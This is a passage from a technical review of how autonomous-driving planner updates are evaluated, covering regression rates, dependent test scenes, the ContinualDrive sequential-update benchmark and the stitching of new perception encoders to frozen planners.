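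The limit is much looser for the rare situations that matter most. If only 40 of the 1,000 scenarios have a pedestrian stepping out, finding no regressions in those 40 is still consistent with a regression rate of over 7% in such situations.

### Why test scenarios are rarely independent

Driving benchmarks contain far fewer independent scenarios than their file counts suggest. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that the 6,019 validation frames in nuScenes come from 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each. If an update caused no regressions there, the rule of three would put the 95% upper limit on the regression rate at 0.05% if frames were treated as independent, and 2% if scenes were. *Language2Drive* (2026) bases one set of NAVSIM intervals on 19 original recordings. An update that caused no regressions in 19 independent recordings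 could still cause them in up to about 15% of similar recordings.

Dependence also distorts McNemar's test. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026), which tested each scene three times, warns that treating the repeats as independent can make p-values too small. If most of the 50 gained scenarios came from two junctions, the p-value of 0.033 would mean very little.

A common remedy is to resample whole drives, which keeps scenes from the same drive together. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, drew drives at random with replacement 2,000 times, recalculated the difference between two models each time, and used the spread of the results as a 95% interval. Resampling doesn't help when a test finds no regressions, because every resample will also have none. In that case the developer has to go back to the rule of three and apply it to the number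 of drives.

Different drives can also pass through the same places. Poh and colleagues found that 89.6% of NAVSIM's test scenes lie within 4 m of a training scene. They retrained three sensor-based planners on a split that kept training and test places apart, then compared them with the originals on scenes that neither version had trained on. The retrained planners scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower out of 100, and the drop was concentrated in places where one of the original training drives had passed. For one of the planners, DiffusionDrive, training at the same place raised the score almost as much as training on the scene itself.

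A developer who trains on a takeover and tests on other recordings from the same junction may therefore overestimate how well the update fixed the problem. Researchers still disagree about the size of this effect. Poh and colleagues, who used recorded scenes, report that Löwens and colleagues saw no drop in performance when they removed Pittsburgh from one planner's training data and tested the planner on a benchmark with partly re-rendered scenes.

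### Severity

The negative flip rate gives every regression the same weight. The 30 losses might all be harsh stops, or one might be a collision with a pedestrian, while the 50 gains might all be smoother lane changes. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends reporting the severity of violations and the worst outcome, so that a high-energy impact doesn't count the same as a minor intervention by a safety filter. A developer could set separate limits before the test, such as no new collisions with people, and then have someone watch all 30 lost scenarios.

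A pass mark can also hide large changes in driving. If a car used to clear a cyclist by 5 cm and now touches the bicycle, that counts as a regression, but a much larger drop in clearance, from 2 m to 10 cm, does not if both runs pass. Keeping the measured distances along with the verdicts lets the auditor find such cases.

### Why two training runs also disagree

Some regressions have nothing to do with the new data. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of ResNet-152 that differed only in their random starting weights. Both classified 78.3% of the test images correctly, but they disagreed on 10.4% of them. If the old copy was right and the new one wrong in half of those disagreements, replacing one with the other would give a negative flip rate of 5.2% with no gain in accuracy. Training can prevent some of these regressions. In a test with a smaller network, adding a penalty for departing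 from the old model, with more weight where the old model was right, cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35% and left the error rate almost unchanged.

Driving papers usually report only how average scores vary between training runs. *CLOVER* (2026) trained a planner with three seeds and found that the NAVSIM score changed by less than 0.02 points, but the three versions could still fail in different scenes. In closed-loop tests, even an average gain can be uncertain. *MOVER* (2026) compared its planner with a control on 220 routes, using three pairs of training runs. The planner completed 2, 1 and 5 more routes than the control, but the 95% interval for the gain in success rate ran from −1.13 to 3.55 percentage points.

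Two networks fine-tuned from the same deployed checkpoint will probably differ less than two networks trained from scratch. The developer can measure this difference by continuing to train the deployed checkpoint several times without the new pedestrian clips, using a different seed each time. If these control runs lose about 25 scenarios each, the new clips probably caused few of the 30 losses. The losses still matter whatever their cause, because the cars will run the checkpoint that fails those 30 scenarios.

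The developer might also train five versions and release the one with the fewest regressions. Its low count would then be partly luck, so the record should list all five, and the chosen version needs a new test on scenarios that were not used to choose it.

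## Benchmark experiments on repeated planner updates

The negative flip rate compares a single update with the deployed checkpoint, but a fleet receives a series of updates, each starting from the previous one's weights. In *Continual Drive*, a November 2026 preprint, Li, Mao and colleagues used their ContinualDrive benchmark to update two planners seven times in a row and check whether they ended up driving better than the original versions. Across 24 core runs, none of the four update methods measurably improved driving in simulation, and some made it much worse.

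### Seven updates in a row

The two planners are PlanTF, which has about 2 million weights, and Diffusion Planner, which has about 6 million and refines random noise into a path in ten steps. Both receive a list of tracked road users, a map and a route, so they correspond only to the planning part of an end-to-end driving network. Li and colleagues trained the deployed version of PlanTF themselves and used the published weights of Diffusion Planner.

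The updates used 413,939 samples of human driving from nuPlan, split into seven groups by scenario type. The main training order was junctions with traffic lights, following a lead vehicle, high lateral acceleration, driving near several vehicles, waiting for pedestrians, pick-up and drop-off areas, and being stationary in traffic. Each update trained the planner on one group for 20 epochs, and the next update continued from the saved checkpoint. An eighth group, high-speed driving, was used only for testing, to show how the updates affected a situation that none of them covered.

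One update method was full fine-tuning. The other three trained adapters, which amounted to 1.62% of PlanTF's weights and 0.61% of Diffusion Planner's. One used adapters alone, another added replay of 512 stored samples from each completed group, and the last added gradient projection. Li and colleagues ran each method on each planner three times, once in the main order, once in that order with a different random seed, and once in reverse order.

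The closed-loop test used 56 scenarios of 20 seconds each, eight from each group. Li and colleagues recorded nuPlan's score and whether the car passed. To pass, the car had to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the drivable area, comply with the driving direction, and reach a progress ratio of at least 0.2. Other road users followed their recorded movements. In a second version, other vehicles reacted to the car. The figures below come from the version with recorded traffic unless stated otherwise.

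### Closed-loop results after the last update

The table gives the results of the main run. In the last column, lost scenarios are regressions and gained ones are repairs.

| Planner and update method | Final score | Change from deployed checkpoint (95% interval) | Scenarios lost / gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF, deployed | 0.528 | – | passes 32 of 56 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.258 | −0.270 (−0.395 to −0.149) | 19 / 4 |
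| Adapters | 0.378 | −0.150 (−0.263 to −0.039) | 12 / 4 |
| Adapters with replay | 0.454 | −0.074 (−0.182 to +0.036) | 9 / 5 |
| Adapters with projection | 0.406 | −0.122 (−0.216 to −0.035) | 9 / 3 |
| Diffusion Planner, deployed | 0.823 | – | passes 48 of 56 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.538 | −0.286 (−0.395 to −0.179) | 14 / 3 |
| Adapters | 0.318 | −0.505 (−0.623 to −0.378) | 28 / 2 |
| Adapters with replay | 0.828 | +0.005 (−0.042 to +0.062) | 1 / 2 |
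| Adapters with projection | 0.832 | +0.009 (−0.054 to +0.074) | 1 / 3 |

Using adapters alone on Diffusion Planner gave the worst result, a negative flip rate of 50%. Replay and projection kept that planner close to its starting performance, but their small gains may be due to chance because the intervals include zero. Both estimates were slightly negative when other vehicles reacted. Li and colleagues calculated the intervals by resampling scenarios, which accounts for the choice of test scenarios but not for differences between training runs.

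Across all 24 runs, two measures and both kinds of traffic, none of the 96 intervals for the change from the deployed checkpoint to the final one lay entirely above zero. Diffusion Planner had little room to improve because it already passed 48 of the 56 scenarios. PlanTF failed 24 at the start, so a lack of room for improvement can't explain why all 48 of its estimates were negative. These estimates are not independent, however, because the runs share a starting checkpoint and a set of test scenarios.

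Many scenarios also switched from pass to fail or from fail to pass, which the totals don't show. On average, an update to PlanTF changed the result on 26% to 29% of the scenarios outside the group it trained on, depending on the method, while the net pass rate fell by 0.6 to 6.0 percentage points. With full fine-tuning, PlanTF failed each of the 32 scenarios it had passed when deployed, at one or more of the main run's seven checkpoints. Some of these changes would have happened with any new data. Pairs of final checkpoints that differed only in their random seed disagreed on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenarios.

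### Open-loop and closed-loop release tests

Li and colleagues argue that the verdict on an update depends on four choices that researchers often leave unstated: whether testing is open-loop or closed-loop, which checkpoint serves as the reference, whether the score covers the last checkpoint or all of them, and the training order and random seed. They varied one choice at a time and found that each changed the verdict in at least one case.

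The open-loop test measured average displacement error on 5,120 recorded samples. The deployed PlanTF had an error of 3.561 m. Six of its 12 final checkpoints had a lower error, but all 12 scored below the deployed model in closed loop. A developer who released every update that lowered the open-loop error would therefore have approved six checkpoints with worse closed-loop scores. For example, after full fine-tuning in reverse order, the error fell to 3.367 m while the closed-loop score fell from 0.528 to 0.364.

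Measuring the error on the first plan in each closed-loop scenario did not solve the problem. That rule would also have approved six runs. Together, the two rules would have approved seven different runs, three of which were measurably worse in closed loop. In the main run with replay, the error on these first plans fell by 1.526 m (interval 0.30 to 3.06 m), so the open-loop gain was probably real. The closed-loop score still dropped by 0.074, although that drop could be due to chance.

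One plausible reason for the disagreement is that an update can lower the average error by correcting a few very inaccurate paths, which may not help in a scenario that the car fails by a few centimetres. The training order also mattered. Four of the six runs that the 5,120-sample test favoured were the reverse-order runs. These ended on the traffic-light group, a kind of scene that the deployed PlanTF had already trained on before the updates began.

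A stricter developer could require the whole interval to show an improvement. This rule would have approved two PlanTF runs if applied to the first-plan error, both with closed-loop scores 0.074 below the deployed checkpoint's. It would have approved none if applied to a score modelled on NAVSIM's. Approving none is better, but the experiment can't show whether the rule would approve a good update, because no PlanTF run improved in closed loop.

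Open-loop tests can also make a useful update look harmful. On the 48 scenarios from other groups, PlanTF's last adapter update in the main run raised the first-plan error by 1.56 m, but in closed loop it raised the average score by 0.226 and gained 13 passes without losing any. These changes are relative to the previous checkpoint, which earlier updates had already damaged. The last update recovered some of the lost performance, but the planner still finished below the deployed version.

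Displacement error detected every collapse. Four Diffusion Planner runs ended with errors between 8.4 and 11.2 m, compared with 2.978 m for the deployed checkpoint, and all four drove badly in closed loop. Across that planner's 12 runs, changes in open-loop and closed-loop results had a rank correlation of 0.78, but this fell to 0.29 without the four collapsed runs. Li and colleagues therefore recommend using open-loop tests to detect collapse and closed-loop tests to decide on release. Because an open-loop test takes little compute, developers can use it to reject a broken checkpoint before simulation.

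### The checkpoint used as the reference

Studies of repeated training often measure forgetting as the drop in a network's score on a task since it finished training on that task. A planner could score 0.53 on junctions before an update, 0.40 after training on junctions, and 0.40 after all later updates. Its measured forgetting would be zero, although it drives worse at junctions than the deployed version.

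Li and colleagues separate the two effects with an identity:

Δ_final = Δ_learned + (6/7) × BWT

Δ_final is the average change from the deployed checkpoint to the last one. Δ_learned is the average change from the deployed checkpoint to the checkpoint immediately after training on each group. BWT, or backward transfer, is the average change after that point for the six groups that later updates could affect. The factor is 6/7 because no update follows the seventh group.

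Pooled over PlanTF's 12 runs, Δ_learned was −0.130 and backward transfer was −0.007, with an interval of −0.096 to +0.086. Backward transfer alone would have shown no detectable forgetting, although the final checkpoints had lost 0.135 on average, about a quarter of the deployed planner's score. It also did not reveal individual regressions, since the later updates lost 116 passes on earlier groups and gained 117.

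In the main run, PlanTF's first update accounted for 44% to 93% of the loss measured just after the planner trained on each group, depending on the method. That update used the traffic-light group, which was familiar from the planner's original training, so new content probably doesn't explain all the damage. Restarting training may have caused some of it. Li and colleagues mention one possible cause for full fine-tuning, which is that some layers rescale their inputs using statistics from the current batch and so depend on how the developer divides the data.

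Backward transfer also misses another loss, in the high-speed group. Diffusion Planner's displacement error there rose from 4.696 m to 7.916 m with replay and 7.249 m with projection, although these methods best preserved performance on the groups in the stream. Replay stored examples only from completed update groups, with none from before deployment, so it did not directly protect high-speed driving. Part of the increase may have a different cause, which also makes that planner's collapse harder to explain.

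### How one group caused a collapse

Diffusion Planner's published weights are a running average of the weights during training, which smooths out the effect of the last few steps. Li and colleagues started from these averaged weights but did not average during their updates. They suggest this may have contributed to the collapse of the version that used only adapters.

The adapter version still scored about 0.79 before the last update of the main run. Training on the stationary group then lowered its score by 0.468, to 0.318. Full fine-tuning had lost more earlier in the stream but lost less at this step, so it finished higher, at 0.538. Averaged over all seven checkpoints, adapters scored higher, at 0.726 against 0.673, though the evidence for that lead is borderline. The average matters to a developer who releases every update, because the cars would drive with each checkpoint until the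 next one arrived.

Training only a small number of weights did not protect the planner, because adapters are active in every scene. In all three runs, the stationary update did 1.75 to 2.02 times as much damage to the other six groups with adapters alone as with full fine-tuning, measured by displacement error. Full fine-tuning may have fit the stationary group through changes that overlapped less with other scenes, but the experiment doesn't isolate this mechanism. In additional runs by Li and colleagues, LoRA collapsed less severely and finished the main order at 0.527.

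When the stationary group came last, replay prevented 98.8% of the rise in displacement error across the other groups, and projection prevented 97.1%. Projection worked even though the optimiser rescaled the projected gradient. In a traced run, this caused about 10% of the change to one set of adapter weights to fall in the protected directions.

When the updates were run in reverse order, the stationary group came first. Replay had nothing stored yet and projection had no earlier directions to protect, so all three adapter versions collapsed. The next update largely reversed the collapse. After the final update, replay was ahead of adapters alone by only 0.011, compared with 0.510 in the main run and 0.460 with the second seed. Li and colleagues also tried placing the stationary group fourth. Adapters alone collapsed at that update and recovered at the next, and replay finished 0.046 ahead.

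A final score can therefore make replay look essential or almost useless, depending on whether the damaging update comes last. For a fleet, the temporary collapse would matter even if the next update repaired it. Li and colleagues recommend reporting the worst checkpoint's score and the average over all checkpoints alongside the final score.

The order changed the overall ranking of methods much more than the random seed did. Li and colleagues measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. Between seeds, tau averaged 0.95 for PlanTF and 0.84 for Diffusion Planner. Between the main order and its reverse, it was 0.41 and −0.03, respectively. Only 9 of 83 comparisons between methods met their criteria for holding under both a new seed and a reversed order.

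It is unclear why the stationary group was so harmful. It was one of the two largest groups, with 100,000 samples, but when Li and colleagues cut every group to 10,000, it still added 3.94 m to the error on the other groups, compared with 8.22 m with all the data. That was far more than any other group added in the same test. Only 4% of the training samples carried nuPlan's "stationary in traffic" label, so the group's name says little about its contents. The lack of weight averaging may have made the planner fragile, but it can't fully explain the collapse, because the same recipe did not cause one on every group and replay avoided one at identical settings.

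### A larger test and joint training

The 56-scenario test could easily miss a modest improvement. Li and colleagues estimate that it had an 80% chance of detecting a score change of about 0.17 for PlanTF or 0.14 for Diffusion Planner. It would probably have missed a 0.10 gain for PlanTF, even though that would be a good result. The main-run intervals are somewhat more informative than this suggests, since they rule out gains above 0.074 for every method.

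To get a better estimate, the researchers expanded the test to 720 scenarios, 630 of them from the seven training groups, and reran the final checkpoints of the eight main runs. All eight scored below their deployed checkpoints with both replayed and reacting traffic, and all had lower pass rates. For Diffusion Planner, the deployed checkpoint scored 0.851, replay 0.820 and projection 0.829, whereas the smaller test had shown slight gains.

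These point estimates have no uncertainty intervals, so the two small losses may not be real. The expanded test makes a hidden improvement less likely, but it is not an independent replication because it includes the core scenarios and Li and colleagues designed it after seeing the core results. They did pick the additional scenarios at random, without using any planner's score.

Li and colleagues also trained each planner on all seven groups shuffled together, to find out how much of the damage came from training on one group at a time. PlanTF with full fine-tuning scored 0.480, compared with 0.258 after the separate updates. Diffusion Planner with adapters scored 0.822, compared with 0.318. Mixing the data avoided much of the loss, but no jointly trained version scored higher than its deployed checkpoint. Better protection against forgetting would probably not have been enough to produce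 a gain from these data with this recipe.

*LiloDriver* (2025) reports that its planner's closed-loop score on a set of difficult nuPlan scenarios rose from 69.92 to 73.10 out of 100 as its memory grew, without any retraining of the network that encodes the scene. The test differs from ContinualDrive's, so the scores aren't comparable.

### What the simulated updates leave out

The planners in ContinualDrive differ most from an end-to-end network in perception. The simulator supplies the objects, so a fault in either planner can't come from a missed pedestrian or a changed image feature. Updating a full network could change both the representation and the planner's response to it. More side effects seem likely there, but ContinualDrive doesn't measure them.

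The updates also differ from the targeted corrections a developer would make after takeovers. Li and colleagues divided existing nuPlan logs into groups, without fleet data or chronological order, and the groups are much less distinct than their names suggest. In five of the seven groups, fewer than 5% of the training samples have the scenario type in the group's name. The lead-vehicle group consists mostly of driving without a lead vehicle. For pick-up and drop-off areas, the training samples come entirely from car parks, while nearly all the test samples show pick-up and drop-off areas. A planner's failure to improve on that group is therefore weak evidence about whether it can learn from relevant examples.

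The training recipe also made good results harder to achieve. Li and colleagues kept the last checkpoint for each group instead of using a validation set to choose a better one. This avoids tuning the updates to the test, but a developer would normally stop when driving got worse. Replay contained no data from before deployment, which a developer who still had it would probably include. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence about how to judge updates than about how often a well-run update programme would fail. Li and colleagues similarly describe the changes of verdict as proof that such cases exist and give no estimate of their frequency.

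The promised release of the code and all checkpoints would let other researchers test whether weight averaging, a smaller learning rate or original training data changes the result.

### Benchmarks with camera input

Two earlier benchmarks include sensor data but are less informative about release decisions. In *Deconfounded Lifelong Learning for Autonomous Driving via Dynamic Knowledge Spaces*, Du, Song and colleagues (2026) used Bench2Drive to train a camera and laser-scanner network on five driving skills in turn. Their method, DeLL, sorts past paths and internal features into clusters and adds a cluster when new data don't fit the existing ones. The planner uses the cluster centres as reference points, which are meant to preserve earlier skills as it learns new ones.

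The table compares DeLL with the ordinary version of the network, TF++. The driving score covers all routes in the test, and the last two columns show success in emergency-braking scenarios.

| Latest skill trained | TF++ driving score | DeLL driving score | TF++ emergency braking | DeLL emergency braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 75.89 | 79.88 | 40.00% | 90.00% |
| Traffic signs | 74.31 | 77.24 | 83.33% | 80.00% |
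| Merging | 72.57 | 75.26 | 51.67% | 68.33% |
| Overtaking | 69.12 | 72.09 | 21.67% | 41.67% |
| Giving way | 60.89 | 68.97 | 26.67% | 51.67% |

DeLL lost less performance than TF++, but its driving score still fell after every update, so if the network had been deployed after the first skill, no later version would have scored higher. Emergency braking declined most when the networks learned to overtake, but TF++ improved greatly at emergency braking after training on traffic signs.

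Du and colleagues compared DeLL with two established methods. Replay reduced forgetting only slightly, from 44.5% to 41.5% of the success rate the network reached just after learning each skill. PackNet, which prunes the network to make room for each new task, reduced it to 34.1%, almost the same as DeLL's 34.0%, but took twice as long to train. The experiment used one training seed and reported no uncertainty intervals, so it isn't a good basis for ranking DeLL above PackNet on retention. Du and colleagues also tested the skills in reverse order and described DeLL as comprehensively better than TF++, but TF++ had a slightly higher driving score after the second skill, 69.53 against DeLL's 69.26.

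DeLL reached a driving score of 86.86 when trained on all the skills together, compared with 68.97 after learning them in sequence. Joint training also worked much better in ContinualDrive. Du and colleagues froze the perception backbone after the first skill, so even this sensor-based test doesn't show what happens when later updates change perception.

*Uncertainty-Guided Never-Ending Learning to Drive* (Lai, Ohn-Bar and colleagues, 2024) introduces ∞-Driver, which learns from a stream of unlabelled video. Five models estimate how the car in the video moved, and the planner learns to imitate the path given by their combined estimate. Where their estimates differ most, the system smooths the path using neighbouring frames. It also favours these samples for replay because they are likely to show something new. The weight on replayed samples grows over time, and by the tenth collection of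 images they account for 90% of the training loss. This should help the network retain old skills, but it reduces the influence of new footage.

According to Li and colleagues, the main evaluation of ∞-Driver is open-loop, and its closed-loop results come from a separate network trained on CARLA data. Because the two sets of results come from different checkpoints, a developer can't use them to tell whether an update that predicts human paths more accurately also drives better.

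## Experiments that replace perception and keep the planner fixed

In ContinualDrive the simulator supplied the objects and only the planner changed. A developer may instead want to install a new perception model, perhaps for a different set of cameras, and keep the planner as it is. This avoids retraining the planner, and some of the existing evidence about how it drives may still apply. But the planner depends on the old perception model's latent representation, and even an equally accurate replacement usually produces a different representation.

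### Two swapped channels

Suppose the old perception model outputs two numbers for the vehicle ahead, first its distance in metres and then the closing speed in metres per second. The planner divides the first by the second to get the time to collision, and brakes hard if it is below 1.5 seconds. A new model outputs the same two numbers in the opposite order, because nothing in its training fixed the order.

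A vehicle 20 m ahead with a closing speed of 5 m/s is four seconds away. With the new model, the planner divides 5 by 20 instead of 20 by 5, gets a quarter of a second, and brakes hard unnecessarily. If the vehicle is 6 m ahead and the closing speed is 12 m/s, it is half a second away, but the planner calculates two seconds and carries on.

A stitching layer can undo the swap by multiplying the new numbers by a matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). The developer can find this matrix from the two scenes above without knowing about the swap. The new model gives (5, 20) where the old one gave (20, 5), and (12, 6) where the old one gave (6, 12), and only one matrix fits both scenes. A matrix can also undo rescaling and mixing, as long as no information has been lost. If the new model gave only the time to collision, no mapping could recover both the distance and the speed.

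### One network and two kinds of stitch

*From Imitation to Exploration* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced RAMBLE, a network for the CARLA simulator that clearly separates perception from planning. An encoder compresses camera images and laser scans into a latent representation, and a decoder turns that representation into a top-down map of the road. For planning, a transformer predicts how the scene will change and a policy chooses the next waypoint. In June 2026, a group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that includes several of RAMBLE's developers replaced the encoder and froze everything after it.

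They hypothesized that a simple mapping can often relate two perception models' representations, so a small layer should restore the old planner's driving with little effort. This assumes that the new representation still contains what the planner needs, mainly the road's geometry and the types and positions of objects. The group trained its perception models on tasks whose labels carry this information, either segmenting the road from above or detecting objects in 3D. In every test, the old and new models were trained on the same task, so the experiments don't cover an update that changes the task.

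The linear stitcher uses 2,048 pairs of representations, one from each encoder for the same scene, and finds the matrix W and offset b that minimise

Σ ‖W z_new + b − z_old‖²

This is an ordinary least-squares problem, which a computer can solve directly.

The second stitcher is a 1×1 convolution. At each position in the representation, it replaces 32 channels with 32 weighted mixtures of them, using the same weights everywhere. That takes 1,024 weights, or 1,056 with offsets. The group trained it on perception labels, with one pass through data from CARLA. If D is the old decoder and y is the correct map, a loss of this kind has the form

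Σ ℓ(D(T(z_new)), y)

where T is the stitcher and ℓ measures the error in the decoded map. The new encoder, old decoder, transformer and policy all stay frozen with either method.

### Driving after three perception changes

The group tested seven perception changes but ran a driving test on only three of them. In this test, the car turns right at a junction without traffic lights and merges into dense traffic from the left, on routes of about 300 m. The unchanged network had a CARLA driving score of 98.58 out of 100.

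| Change to perception | No repair | Planner retrained | Planner fine-tuned | Linear stitch | Convolutional stitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New random starting weights | 34.91 | 99.12 | 96.24 | 96.00 | 98.51 |
| Six cameras instead of four | 15.31 | 97.56 | 97.97 | 43.79 | 91.19 |
| Encoder trained on nuScenes | 34.76 | 35.10 | 31.35 | 35.63 | 89.88 |

In the first row, the new encoder had the same design and training data as the old one and differed only in its random starting weights. This difference alone cut the car's score by almost two-thirds, and any of the four repairs fixed the problem. The linear stitcher did worse when the cameras changed. The convolutional stitcher recovered most of the loss in that case but scored about six points below retraining.

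In the six-camera case, retraining took 22.18 hours and 70,000 steps of driving in the simulator. Convolutional stitching took 0.91 hours and linear stitching 0.02, with no extra driving. The paper's abstract includes the reduction from 22.18 to 0.91 hours alongside the nuScenes result, but the detailed comparison of time and driving steps covers only the six-camera case. The step counts measure how much driving each method needed to regain 90% of the original performance. Retraining never reached that level with the nuScenes encoder.

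The group attributes the convolutional stitcher's advantage to its greater expressiveness. That explanation is doubtful, because a 1×1 convolution is itself a linear mapping unless a non-linear step follows it, and using the same weights at every position restricts it further. The stitchers also differed in their training data and objectives. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) describes how direct matching can be too strict because it ignores which differences matter to later layers. Matching on the final task can instead be too forgiving, since it can exploit irregularities in the models. Training the linear stitcher on the same labels as the convolutional one would help show whether the advantage comes from the architecture or the training.

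### Why retraining failed with the nuScenes encoder

The group concludes that changing the planner cannot resolve the mismatch between nuScenes and CARLA. A more likely explanation is that the stitcher was trained on labelled CARLA scenes and passed its output to a policy that could already drive there, while retraining had neither advantage. The new encoder had been trained on real streets and worked badly on simulated ones. With its own decoder, it scored 0.501 on nuScenes but 0.178 in CARLA for overlap between predicted and correct maps, on a scale from 0 to 1. Retraining left this encoder unchanged, so the policy had to learn to drive from its output. The stitcher could learn what the features should mean in the simulator directly from the CARLA labels.

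The features must have contained much of the necessary information, since about a thousand weights were enough to extract it. A retrained planner is far larger and could probably represent a similar mapping, so the failure may have more to do with the training signal or the length of training. Li, Jiang and colleagues report that reinforcement learning often needs more than a million steps to settle, which takes about a week in CARLA. But too little training can't be the whole explanation, because 70,000 steps were enough in the six-camera case.

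The car completed 45% to 48% of the route on average, whether it drove without repair, with retraining or with fine-tuning. The merge begins 100 to 150 m into a 300 m route, so many of these runs probably ended around the junction.

The comparison was therefore a fair test of two ways to use a fixed encoder, but not of the best way to update the car. A developer with labelled CARLA scenes could also fine-tune the new encoder on them, and the comparison did not include that option. The result of 89.88 is good evidence that a stitch can reconnect a planner to a poorly matched encoder, but weak evidence that stitching is better than retraining, which scored higher in both of the other cases.

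### Whether better perception reaches the planner

The group measured only perception for the other four changes. The table shows all seven changes. The scores are map overlap, except in the last row, which gives detection precision. Both metrics range from 0 to 1.

| Change to perception | New model with its own decoder | Old model | New encoder, old decoder, no stitch | Linear stitch | Convolutional stitch |
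|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New random starting weights | 0.586 | 0.593 | 0.203 | 0.567 | 0.563 |
| Different type of autoencoder | 0.604 | 0.593 | 0.207 | 0.575 | 0.566 |
| Cameras only | 0.556 | 0.593 | 0.188 | 0.515 | 0.522 |
| Laser scanner only | 0.575 | 0.593 | 0.191 | 0.526 | 0.514 |
| Six cameras instead of four | 0.601 | 0.593 | 0.186 | 0.313 | 0.542 |
| Trained on nuScenes, map task | 0.178 | 0.601 | 0.183 | 0.390 | 0.499 |
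| Trained on nuScenes, detection task | 0.011 | 0.623 | 0.000 | not applicable | 0.391 |

Every stitched score was lower than the old model's. Two of the new models were slightly better than the old one with their own decoders, but neither kept that advantage after stitching. The experiments therefore show that a stitch can preserve driving after perception changes, but not that it can pass on an improvement, which is the usual reason for updating perception.

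The linear stitcher is trained to reproduce the old representation, including its mistakes. If the old model missed pedestrians in fog and the new one detects them, a stitcher that matched the old representation perfectly would hide them from the planner again. A stitcher trained on labels could do better because the labels would include the pedestrians, but it would still have to represent them in a form the old decoder and planner can use. If the new model had also learned to recognise that a pedestrian was looking at a phone, the old planner would have no input for that.

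The perception scores also don't reliably predict driving performance. With linear stitching, the six-camera encoder had a lower map overlap score than the nuScenes encoder (0.313 versus 0.390) but a higher driving score (43.79 versus 35.63). A good overlap score for the other changes therefore can't replace a driving test.

The stitching test used a driving scenario in which RAMBLE already did well. In the 2024 paper, RAMBLE scored 96.51 in this scenario, its second-best result out of 38, and as low as 41.67 in others. It also ran 1.76 red lights per kilometre on longer routes, because its developers hadn't included a penalty for doing so. The junction in the stitching test has no traffic lights, so the test couldn't show this fault or whether a new encoder made it worse.

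### What stitching offers an auditor

After a stitched update, an auditor can use a hash to confirm that the planner hasn't changed. The only new weights between perception and planning are in the stitcher. To check this interface, which is otherwise hard to test, the auditor can run the old and new perception models on the same recordings and compare what reaches the planner in each scene. The scenes with the largest differences are good candidates for closed-loop tests.

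But the stitch is only a small part of the update, because the whole perception model has changed too. Removing only the stitch would leave the planner with a representation it can't use, and driving tests in that condition produced scores between 15 and 35. To reverse the update, the developer has to remove the stitch and restore the old perception model, along with the old cameras if those have changed. The release record should therefore list the perception model, stitch and planner as one tested combination.

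Compatibility becomes harder to manage over a series of updates. If a developer matches each new perception model to the previous stitched one, small errors can accumulate. Matching every version to the original representation avoids this, but the developer must keep the original encoder and suitable recordings, and the planner remains limited to what that encoder could represent. The Shanghai group tested only single replacements, so its results don't show how many successive updates a planner could support.

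### A good average match can still fail

Least squares favours a mapping with a small average squared error, even if the error is concentrated in a few important scenes. Suppose one mapping is exact in 990 of 1,000 scenes and off by 1 unit in the 10 where a pedestrian steps out. Its mean squared error is 0.01. Another is off by 0.2 units in every scene, for a mean squared error of 0.04. Fitting the stitcher by least squares would select the first, although the second might be much safer.

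In *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) used matched images to connect encoders and controllers from separately trained game-playing networks. In a car-racing game, average scores ranged from −49 to 351 without alignment and from 626 to 859 with it. In a spacecraft-landing game, the aligned networks scored only 8 to 52 under normal gravity, compared with about 200 for networks trained as a whole. The results differed between the games even though the matched representations were close on average in both, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.99, where 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction. Ricciardi and colleagues suspect that landing is sensitive to small mismatches, which can build up into a crash. Merging into traffic may be similar, since a small error in estimating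 a gap can decide whether the car goes.

*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) uses how well two representations agree on which inputs are similar to derive an upper limit on the error after stitching. But that limit applies to expected error over many inputs, so it doesn't guarantee that a stitched network will respond correctly to a particular pedestrian.

The matched scenes can also be hard to collect. Ricciardi and colleagues recoloured images or replayed identical actions in a deterministic game. *Perception Stitching* (2024) requires a robot arm to repeat its earlier movements with the new cameras. A car can't repeat a drive through traffic exactly. If only the perception model changes, the developer can run both versions on stored recordings, but a new camera layout requires a simulator or test cars with both sets of cameras. Training on labels doesn't require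 matched scenes, but the developer has to label the scenes.

A successful stitch also does not prove that two perception models rely on the same information. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) successfully stitched even clustered random noise into image classifiers. An auditor should therefore also change the input, for example by removing a pedestrian from a simulated scene, and check that the stitched network's plan changes as it should.

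### DriveAdapter and later designs

The idea of adapting perception to a frozen planner is older than the RAMBLE experiments. In 2023, *DriveAdapter* (Jia, Gao and colleagues) took a planner that had learned to drive in CARLA from perfect maps of its surroundings and connected it to a perception model that predicted those maps from cameras and a laser scanner. The planner scored 74.2 with perfect maps and 8.9 with predicted ones. With predicted maps, the car completed 93.2% of the route on average but committed many infractions.

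To close this gap, Jia and colleagues added adapters throughout the planner. They trained each adapter to combine the planner's internal features with the perception model's features and reproduce what the planner would have computed from a perfect map. Where hand-written safety rules had overridden the original planner, they trained the adapters on the corrected action instead. The driving score rose to 61.7. It was 47.2 with adapters only in the early layers and 54.3 with adapters only in the late layers.

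When Jia and colleagues let the planner's weights change too, the score fell to 49.0, which they attribute to catastrophic forgetting. This supports freezing the planner when the new training is imitation on a limited dataset, but it isn't a general rule, since fine-tuning RAMBLE's planner worked well in two of the three driving cases. DriveAdapter also addressed a different problem, the gap between perfect and imperfect perception. Its adapters are spread through the planner, so an auditor would find them harder to isolate than a single stitch.

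Later work tried to reduce that gap before training the network. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) changed the rule-based driver that produces training examples in CARLA so that it reacts mainly to things the network's own sensors can detect. With the same network and the same amount of data, this raised the driving score on long routes from 22.51 to 34.05. A redesigned network trained on more of this data scored 95 on Bench2Drive. Because the approach produces a new network, it doesn't help a developer who wants to keep a planner already in service.

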